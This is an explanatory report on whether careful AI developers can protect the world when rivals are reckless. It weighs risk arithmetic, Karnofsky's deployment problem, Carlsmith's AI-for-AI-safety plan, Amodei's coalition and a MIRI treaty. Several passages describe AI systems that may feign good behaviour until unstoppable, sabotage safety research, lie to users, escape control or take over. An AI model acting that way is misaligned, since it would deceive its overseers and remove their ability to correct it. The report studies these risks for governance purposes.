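# Is It Enough for Some AI Developers to Be Safe?

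## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Several companies and governments are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Some of these developers accept costly limits on what they train or release to lower that risk, while others accept fewer limits or none. The damage from a catastrophe would spread beyond the developer that caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build such systems, treats the loss as falling on winner and loser alike. So a developer can take every precaution and still suffer from what a rival does. The question is how much protection people get when only some developers are careful, and whether that is enough.

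"Careful developers" here means developers that accept costly limits to reduce catastrophic risk. The term describes their conduct and doesn't imply that their systems are safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets a more demanding standard, under which a developer acts responsibly if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence for the estimate of that risk is good enough. A company could delay releases, drop projects and pay for years of testing without meeting that standard, because it may not know how.

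Misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that in 2025 several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

Loss of control means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. People often use the term much more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails technically qualifies, and reports a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that runs from "deviation" (harm too small to have national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe damage that people could contain with difficulty) to "strict" loss of control (permanent damage of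 the greatest severity). This report uses the narrower definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes from the international report, which excludes mild cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Misuse takes somebody with a harmful aim. Loss of control takes only a mistake, and a careful developer can make one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the same scale. Much of the writing on loss of control is about human extinction, which is far above that threshold.

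"Other developers" has a broader meaning here than usual. It covers everyone else who can build, alter or run a dangerous system: companies that trail the leaders, state programmes, people who download a published model and change it, and thieves who copy a model from a company's servers. The downloaders and thieves may be unable to build a model, but they can still be dangerous because running one takes far fewer resources than making one.

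### Why a model is expensive to make and cheap to copy

An AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a user's question. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which people count in AI chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

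Some round numbers, chosen for illustration and describing no particular model, show how far apart the two are. Take a model with 400 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training costs about 6 FLOP per weight for every word-piece of text, and inference about 2. Training on 15 trillion word-pieces then takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would need about 2,900 years to train the model, so the developer uses some 17,000 chips for two months. An answer of 1,000 word-pieces takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 = 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip can do in two seconds. Real answers come more slowly because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. One chip also has too little memory to hold the model. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on eight chips with 80 gigabytes each.

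The real figures for training are about this large or larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Those chips also have to work in sync because they keep sharing their corrections to the weights. Inference doesn't require this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that separate batches of requests can run on chips that aren't closely linked.

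The developer therefore pays the large cost of training once and gets a file of weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against weight theft, describes the weights as the whole investment in compact form, which a thief can reuse or modify at almost no extra cost. Publishing the weights has much the same effect as theft. When anyone may download a model's weights, it is called an open-weight model. Developers cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that there is no shared means of monitoring open-weight models that users run on their own machines.

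Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the file that contains it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used this method to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it helps developers who are behind but does little directly to advance the most capable models.

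A serious objection to the idea that only the weights matter is that newer systems get part of their ability from long computation at the time of use, working through many intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which training compute stops growing while the compute used to run models rises a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as the leading companies use theirs would then pay most of the total cost himself. This seems right, but the danger depends on how many copies the thief needs. Eight chips run one copy, which may be enough for somebody who wants help with a single weapon, while running a hundred thousand copies as hackers still requires a data centre.

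### Where the worry comes from

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, gave a short early statement of the problem, on the website of the research group AI Impacts. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The title echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes devastation the default outcome. Bergal's scenario is that a very large number of people become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone can build the safe kind. She thought this especially likely under four conditions:

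- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on software more than on compute.
- The compute that individuals can get hold of grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing methods than safe AGI is.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, either because their security is bad or because someone is willing to go as far as extorting it from their researchers.

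She added a variant in which safe AGI does come first but cannot protect people against the unsafe AGI that follows soon after. Much of the later argument depends on this variant.

Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, when large organisations did most of the frontier work and small teams soon reproduced it for far less money. She was unsure whether she had found a distinct class of scenario. The condition about software now looks doubtful for leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. But her scenario could still happen if a few rich organisations pay for the training and the results then spread, as files or through distillation, leaving large numbers of people with dangerous systems.

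AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme run by BlueDot Impact, later gave a fuller account of the same global vulnerability, drawing on Bostrom and several others. The account rests on two factors. First, developers may learn to build powerful AI well before anyone learns to build it safely, partly because researchers may need access to the dangerous systems to work out the safeguards. Second, the ability to build powerful AI may spread quickly, so that many actors gain it during that delay. A minority of them, perhaps a single actor with good intentions, is then enough to cause global harm.

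The course team gives several reasons why a developer might go ahead despite the danger. It may misjudge the danger, or expect the winner to take everything. It collects all the gains from deploying early but bears only a small fraction of the added risk. It may also reason that a worse actor will deploy if it does not, which pushes the worse actor to hurry as well. These reasons could apply even if making AI safe were not extraordinarily hard and only caused a modest delay. The programme's list of remedies includes slowing the spread, deterring reckless deployment, giving rivals credible assurances and speeding up safety research. The programme also notes the worry that too much central control over AI could bring other dangers, such as lasting authoritarian rule.

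### Three kinds of shared good

Safety from catastrophe is what economists call a public good. It protects people whether or not they contributed to it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, where people benefit from what others provide and contribute little themselves. The expert survey describes this problem in AI, where a developer that slows down for safety becomes less competitive while the benefit goes to society at large.

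In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the trouble depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates his three cases with a city that needs a wall. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of the n members, the city's safety depends on one of these:

- **Total effort**, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The wall is as strong as the builders' combined work makes it.
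- **Weakest link**, min(x₁, …, xₙ). The wall varies in height, and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point.
- **Best shot**, max(x₁, …, xₙ). There are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

The weakest-link case is in one respect the least hopeless, because nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's section of wall when a gap in their own lets the enemy in on them too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments supported this prediction.

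But this is reassuring only if the members want roughly the same thing. Varian shows that when they differ, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for everyone. Adding more members with varied costs makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less so, because each newcomer might be the one with the highest cost of care. For AI, that member would be whichever developer thinks the danger is smallest or stands to gain most from moving fast. Under total effort, the law need only fine the member who could prevent failure most cheaply, but under the weakest link, Varian finds, it has to set a standard of care and make whoever falls below it pay.

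The standard theory also leaves out a way for one party to protect itself when others don't. Hirshleifer's example was a low island where each resident builds a dyke along his stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident can run a dyke around all of his land, including the border with his neighbour. On a square island with two residents, this means building five lengths of dyke in total, when four would be enough if they cooperated. But the resident who builds the inner dyke stays dry whatever his neighbour does. Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good therefore depends partly on whether a country can protect itself whatever other countries do. It can secure its own computer networks, but it is much less clear what it could build to protect itself from a system that has escaped everyone's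 control.

Four views of the problem dominate the debate, and they differ on which kind of good AI safety is.

In the view that careful leaders can protect everyone, safety is a best-shot good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the single best effort. The safest and most capable developer would use its systems to find weaknesses, repair them and hold off dangerous systems built elsewhere. The writer Holden Karnofsky calls the question of what such a developer should do with its position the deployment problem.

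People who think every developer must be bound treat safety as a weakest-link good, meaning that one reckless project can undo the care of all the others.

People who expect dangerous abilities to spread and who want society to adapt mostly have total effort in mind, where software maintainers, hospitals, laboratories and many others each add some protection. People with this view are also the most inclined to believe in inner dykes.

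Like the case for binding everyone, the view that rival states will deter one another assumes that overall safety depends on the least safe project. The two differ on how to make that project safer. Under deterrence, states would threaten any rival whose project looks too dangerous, which doesn't require the rival's consent.

These views can be compatible. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats shared standards for assessing systems as a total-effort good, basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction as a weakest-link good, and research breakthroughs as a best-shot good. If one laboratory discovers a method that makes AI systems safe, no other laboratory needs to discover it, but each developer still has to use it. Adoption is therefore closer to a weakest-link good, even though discovery is a best-shot good. Anyone who hopes that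 the leading developers will protect everyone has to explain how those developers' systems would help against developers that never adopt the method.

### Ten developers

An invented example makes the disagreement easier to see. Ten developers each carry a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the chances are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if all ten avoid catastrophe, so the total risk is

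1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀),

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the ten individual risks. With every p at 5% this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Now let eight of the developers become careful and cut their own risk to 0.5%.

| Illustrative case | Each of the eight | Each of the other two | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is careful | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Eight are careful | 0.5% | 5% | 13% |
| All ten are careful | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
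| Eight are careful, and their safe systems halve the danger from the other two | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Eight are careful, and their restraint leads the other two to take more risks | 0.5% | 15% | 31% |

If eight out of ten developers are careful, the total risk falls by about two thirds, to 13%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the other two, and the eight cannot remove that part by becoming even safer themselves. If they cut their own risk to zero, the total would still be just under 10%.

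The effect of the eight on the other two can matter as much as their own safety. If the eight produce good defences, the total risk falls to 9%. If they slow down and the other two see a chance to win by rushing, it rises to 31%. Restraint by the eight would do more harm than good if it pushed the risk from each of the other two above about 21%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the eight would raise or lower the risk from the other two.

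The example also fixes the number of developers at ten. Suppose a thief publishes a model's weights, and the number of other developers rises from two to ten, each with a 5% risk. The total risk is then 42%, slightly higher than when nobody was careful.

Independence is an even shakier assumption. Developers use similar methods and copy one another, so they may well share flaws. In the extreme case, all ten systems share a single flaw and either all fail or none do. If each has a 5% risk, the total risk is also 5%. It stays at 5% after eight developers cut their risk to 0.5%, because the other two still fail as often as before. Perfectly shared flaws therefore make safety in this example a pure weakest-link good, whereas with independent risks any developer that reduces its own risk also lowers the total.

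People who disagree about whether careful developers are enough mostly disagree about these inputs. The number of other developers, and how soon they appear, depends on the leaders' measured lead and on who can get the chips. The leaders' technology determines whether 0.5% is a believable figure for a careful developer and whether that developer's systems could halve the danger from anyone else. The 15% is a guess about how rivals respond to restraint. Moving from the table's second row to its third requires the last two developers to accept limits they have not chosen, which takes laws that cover them and a way to check that they comply.

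## The view that careful developers at the front can protect everyone

Karnofsky's deployment problem faces anyone about to build an AI system that may be extremely powerful and may be dangerous. Hurrying could cause a catastrophe, but waiting could let someone less careful cause one. A developer whose system turns out to be both powerful and safe still has to decide what to do about others building dangerous ones. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky compared the situation to racing through a minefield where any mine could kill all the runners.

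Karnofsky assumes that AI able to automate science and technology could arrive this century, that such systems might form dangerous aims of their own, and that preventing this might take a lot of extra work. Researchers call this work alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. It may also be hard to tell whether the work has succeeded, since training a system out of bad behaviour may only teach it to behave well until nobody can stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who found out how his daughters would treat him only once he had given them his kingdom.

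He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers together have enough power to "contain" the incautious ones, meaning either to stop them from deploying dangerous systems or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. The second option makes the task easier, because careful developers don't have to prevent every reckless project if they can limit the damage. But they need powerful AI of their own to do this. If everyone who worried about catastrophe stopped building AI, the strongest systems would probably belong to people who didn't worry about it.

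### What a careful leader would do

The first job is alignment. Karnofsky suggests that developers build limited systems, without large ambitions, to automate safety research, have AI systems check one another, and study what happens inside a system as well as how it behaves. He warns that making a system safe enough to trust with power could take much more work, and different work, than making it safe enough to sell. If so, a company that only follows its customers' demands would stop too early.

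A careful leader would also measure the danger and show it to others, for instance by deliberately training a system to display a dangerous pattern without being very dangerous itself. Finding that the danger is low would be useful too, because careful developers could then proceed with less hesitation.

Deciding what to publish is difficult. Karnofsky would spread safety methods widely, share evidence of the best systems' capabilities more selectively, and keep weights secret. But evidence that a system is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful, and rivals may learn from it what to aim for. Keeping weights from a state's hackers could also take far better security than a business would normally buy.

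Two companies that would both prefer to go slowly may still rush because each fears the other. They could agree to share safety information or even merge, though they would have to design the deal carefully to stay within antitrust law.

Karnofsky suggests monitoring for projects that no agreement covers. He imagines researchers devising tests for dangerous systems and leading companies promising not to build or deploy any system that fails. Newer companies would feel pressure from staff and investors to make similar promises, and governments would eventually write them into regulations and treaties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, is roughly the type of promise he describes.

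The last item is defensive deployment, which means holding a system back until it is safe and then putting it to use urgently. If many people use safe AI to find and repair security holes, a dangerous system of similar ability has fewer holes to exploit. It also has to compete with safe systems for money and allies.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these actions make an argument that careful leaders could protect everyone. Each step has its own premises.

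1. A careful developer gains a lead. This assumes that care doesn't slow it down so much that it falls behind, and that others can't simply copy its models.
2. It spends the lead on making its systems safe. The lead has to be long enough for the work, and the developer has to be able to tell when the work is done. It also has to be willing to use up its advantage while competitors close in.
3. It uses those systems to speed up safety research and strengthen defences. This assumes that AI becomes useful for such work before it becomes too dangerous to use, and that defenders gain enough from it to keep up with attackers.
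4. It passes on its safety methods so that they cost others less. The methods have to work on other developers' systems, and cost has to be what was holding those developers back. Somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary may not adopt them at any price, and somebody planning an attack will remove them.
5. It helps governments find and stop the dangerous projects that remain. This assumes that such projects leave traces and that governments will act in time, including against projects abroad.

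The last three of the argument's five steps can partly substitute for one another, which makes the argument sturdier than if every step had to succeed. In the earlier example of ten developers, defences that halved the danger from the two careless ones cut the total risk from 13% to 9%. If the careful eight instead make safety measures cheap enough for one of those two to adopt them fully, the total also falls to 9%. If they do both, it falls to about 7%. The first two steps have no substitutes, because a developer without a lead has no time to spare, and one whose own systems are unsafe would spread the danger by deploying them.

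Karnofsky isn't especially hopeful that careful developers at the front can protect everyone. Even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers could skip that extra work.

### Using AI to make AI safe

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the third step into a separate strategy. He distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, which is how capable its best system is, from its safety range, which is how capable a system can be while the developer can still handle it safely. Loss of control becomes a risk when the frontier moves outside the range.

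Two feedback loops affect the outcome. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do AI research, which produces more capable systems that do the research faster. In the safety loop, the developer uses AI systems it can already control to improve alignment, risk evaluation and ways to restrain development. These improvements let it safely use more capable systems for further safety work. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up only capabilities work while safety research is still limited by the pace of human researchers, Carlsmith expects that developers will quickly build systems they cannot control, unless they greatly restrain development.

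The work he has in mind includes much more than alignment research. AI could prove mathematically that important software is secure, watch for rogue systems, or help make vaccines faster. It could also help rivals find deals both would accept and design chips that reveal how their owners use them.

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are able enough to improve safety radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Developers would try to reach this sweet spot, stay in it as long as possible and do as much safety work there as they could. A year of restraint helps more in the sweet spot than before it, because the AI systems can do more safety work in that year.

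He does not claim that the zone exists, and he names three basic objections to the whole plan:

- People may be unable to judge whether the AI's safety work is any good.
- An AI system that wants power may deliberately do bad safety work while doing good work on capabilities.
- Any system able enough to help may already be able to take over.

Of these worries, sabotage seems the most difficult for the view that careful leaders are enough, because a developer could sincerely follow the plan and still end up with a faster capabilities loop and a safety loop that only appears to work.

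The picture also shows only one developer. A commenter on the essay objected that each developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed this elsewhere and had deliberately chosen a simple model. The omission matters here because the safety loop protects people from the developer that runs it, but protects them from other developers only if it also yields defences, cheaper methods or enforceable limits.

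### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the leading role to a coalition of democracies, which he proposed in 2024. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, set out what its members would do. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for repression at home. The benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion would grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

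His main premise is that AI will soon be the dominant source of military and economic power. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. A nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

A coalition of democracies would not necessarily be careful, so Amodei proposes common rules under which independent experts would test the most powerful models and governments could block unsafe releases. If members joined the coalition without adopting those rules, it would be ahead without being careful, and the argument would fail at the second step.

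By September, Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry (Carlsmith's capabilities loop), and he hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" for alignment. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

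This limit is tight. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead of an equally fast rival, then slows to two thirds of its speed while the rival doesn't slow. The rival catches up after 36 months, in which the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress. Slowing has therefore gained the leader 12 months, exactly the lead it started with. Slowing more sharply only uses up the same 12 months sooner. So gaining an extra year or two requires a lead of a year or two, unless the rival slows as well, which it might if it has been copying the leader or can't get enough chips. Much therefore depends on how long the leads are. Anthropic bases its case for democratic leadership largely on compute, in which it says democracies have a substantial advantage.

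In November Amodei (2026) put more weight on leading by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The fourth step could plausibly work this way, though the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story. It would also work only on companies that compete for the same people, not on a state programme or a thief.

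### A single decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the most drastic version. In a "pivotal act", the first group to control a sufficiently powerful AI uses it once to make it impossible for anyone else to build a dangerous one. His usual example was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he said this wasn't the act he would choose. Carlsmith quotes him as saying he would accept a powerful AI that performed such a task with a "less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people". Accepting that risk is reasonable only for someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly die otherwise.

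Yudkowsky doesn't think today's developers can do this. As of early 2024, he and his colleague Nate Soares held that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

The researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 to developers even planning a pivotal act. A laboratory that intends to shut down everyone else by force gives its rivals and governments good reason to fear it. They are then less likely to cooperate and more likely to race, and the laboratory's own staff may not trust the people in charge. The harm begins when the laboratory forms this intention, long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. This seems to me the decisive argument against a company adopting such a plan, because keeping it secret wouldn't solve the problem. A company caught hiding the plan would look even more threatening.

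A defender can reply that if a single reckless project would kill everyone, somebody has to stop every such project, however unpopular that is. But this doesn't show that one group must do it with a single action. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that many actions could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being pivotal. Carlsmith agrees and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

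The three versions would have very different effects on other developers. Carlsmith would mostly rely on better defences against them and better ways to restrain them. Amodei's coalition would cut them off from chips until they accepted its rules. A pivotal act would shut them down whether or not they agreed.

### Whether the view can justify any race

Any developer can believe that it is the careful one. Karnofsky noted that a developer should in principle deploy a system when holding it back would be riskier, but that it has to guess at both risks and has every incentive to think its own system safer than the others. Politicians can make the same argument for staying ahead without the concern for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because the United States had to keep its lead over China, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also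 wants to keep the lead, but he argues that it allows democracies to slow down.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is badly inadequate, so the first race doesn't justify the second. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

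Amodei answers that a developer can influence others by example even when it is behind, but can do so more effectively when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this, or why it would then stop. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own side. He says that people who race to the brink and promise to brake at the last second deserve scepticism, and that "AI for AI safety" could give cover to dangerous development.

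I think the objection succeeds against anyone who can't say in advance when they would use their lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which abilities the lead should be in, how large it should be, and how long it should last. Without answers, a developer can always decide that its lead is still too small to use.

One partial way out is to lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. Denying chips to China does this without making American AI more capable. But Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the coalition as Cold War logic. Amodei can answer that membership is open to countries that meet the standards, but the offer may look much like a threat to a government that expects those standards to end its rule.

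### Who has the authority to stop others

A private company can make its own systems safe, publish its methods and sell defences without anyone's permission, but it has no right to inspect a competitor or shut one down. Carlsmith's list of possible tools includes cyberattacks on dangerous projects, which would ordinarily be crimes if a company carried them out on its own initiative.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that the industry should not set even its own limits. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects evaluators who earn a fraction of an Anthropic salary to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.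 He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Amodei concedes much of this. In June he wrote that he did not think it safe to entrust AI fully to either companies or governments, and he wants governments to require evaluators at every leading company. He defends voluntary standards as a stopgap, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time while AI advances quickly. Karpf replies that Amodei favours regulations that would give Anthropic an advantage. That is a reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Early experience with voluntary access does support Karpf, since Mowshowitz reported in December that companies were giving evaluators less than the full employee-like access they had promised, partly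 to protect their intellectual property.

So the fifth step is up to governments, and the careful developer can only give them evidence and tools. Even a government has legal authority only over developers in its jurisdiction. For projects in other countries, Karnofsky lists possible measures ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare and military attack.

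## The view that no one anywhere may build dangerous systems

Sanctions and attacks are one way to deal with a dangerous project abroad. Another is a worldwide agreement that forbids such projects. A ban goes further than requiring every developer to be careful. In the earlier example, ten careful developers still posed a total risk of 5%. Supporters of a ban would find that far too high, and many of them doubt that any developer could get its own risk as low as the 0.5% assumed there.

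The general argument doesn't depend on AI. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed right. Bostrom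 considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

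- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.

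A published AI model that let one person kill millions would be much like Bostrom's example of a weapon that anyone could make with a battery and glass. The race between developers is closer to another of his examples. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. If they had instead found a 1% chance, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would accept the risk and get there first, even though nobody wanted a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that extra caution by one party may not help much in such a race, and would do basically nothing against the weapon that anyone could make.

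So if the urn holds a black ball, prevention has to reach everyone who could use it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds one, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His argument doesn't show that AI is a black ball.

### Why AI might be such a technology

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that superintelligence is one of these dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or edit those goals by hand. Developers haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards or stopping models from lying to users. The hardest problems may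 appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. On this argument, the first superintelligence would probably escape control whoever built it, so a careful developer would be little safer than a reckless one.

Scher and colleagues offer this view as a set of intuitions and do not fully defend it. They think that many experts' estimate of around a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban, since no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. They also reject Carlsmith's plan of using AI to make AI safe, partly because they share his worry that any system capable enough to help may be too dangerous to use. They grant that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

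They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are for matching today's most capable systems, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, gets to a similar conclusion partly by another route. In his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, one of its chapters, lists four ways a race to AGI can end:

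- An agreement or outside force stops it.
- One party wins and stops the others.
- The racers destroy one another's capacity to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks whoever wins the race to AGI would have to disempower everyone else, because otherwise others would soon have AGI too. Rival governments, some with nuclear weapons, would see this coming and try to seize or destroy the project first. If nobody won, developers racing at full speed would lose control of their systems, or several hostile powers would each have AGI. He concludes that unless people stop the race, it will end in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner.

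This argument should interest governments that trust their own engineers, because an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would still frighten their rivals. But his list omits the possibility that progress in the race stalls before anyone reaches superintelligence. He also assumes that rivals would notice the danger in time to attack and would rather go to war than come second.

### What the agreement would require

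The MIRI researchers wrote their proposal as a treaty led by the United States and China. It limits the size of training runs and of clusters, which are groups of linked chips. Cluster size is measured in H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
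| Any training below those bans | 10²² FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together | Capacity of 16 H100s | Declared and monitored site |

Some models already exceed the main limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the illustrative model in the first section would take 36 times the limit. The researchers call their numbers best guesses. They would prefer to base the limits on what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

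The limits on training and on chips work together. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴, which would slow a secret developer with an unmonitored cluster. The limit in the second row of the table is weaker. The same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so somebody could alter an open-weight model beyond the legal limit without owning enough chips to be monitored. The researchers acknowledge that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100s.

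Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared sites, where inspectors would check how the chips were being used. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models. Larger permitted training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

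Limits on computing would not be enough if better methods kept making small training runs more powerful. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. It would forbid funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The researchers count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

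Enforcement would begin with questions and inspections, followed by sanctions or an order to give up hardware. If those failed, the members could disrupt the project by other means. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site. But the treaty's executive council would have to consent to the inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Enforcement between those two would depend on their own spies, on informants (whom the treaty would protect and offer asylum), and on what each threatened to do if it caught the other cheating.

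The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include strong protection against misuse and a record of several years in which researchers solved alignment problems.

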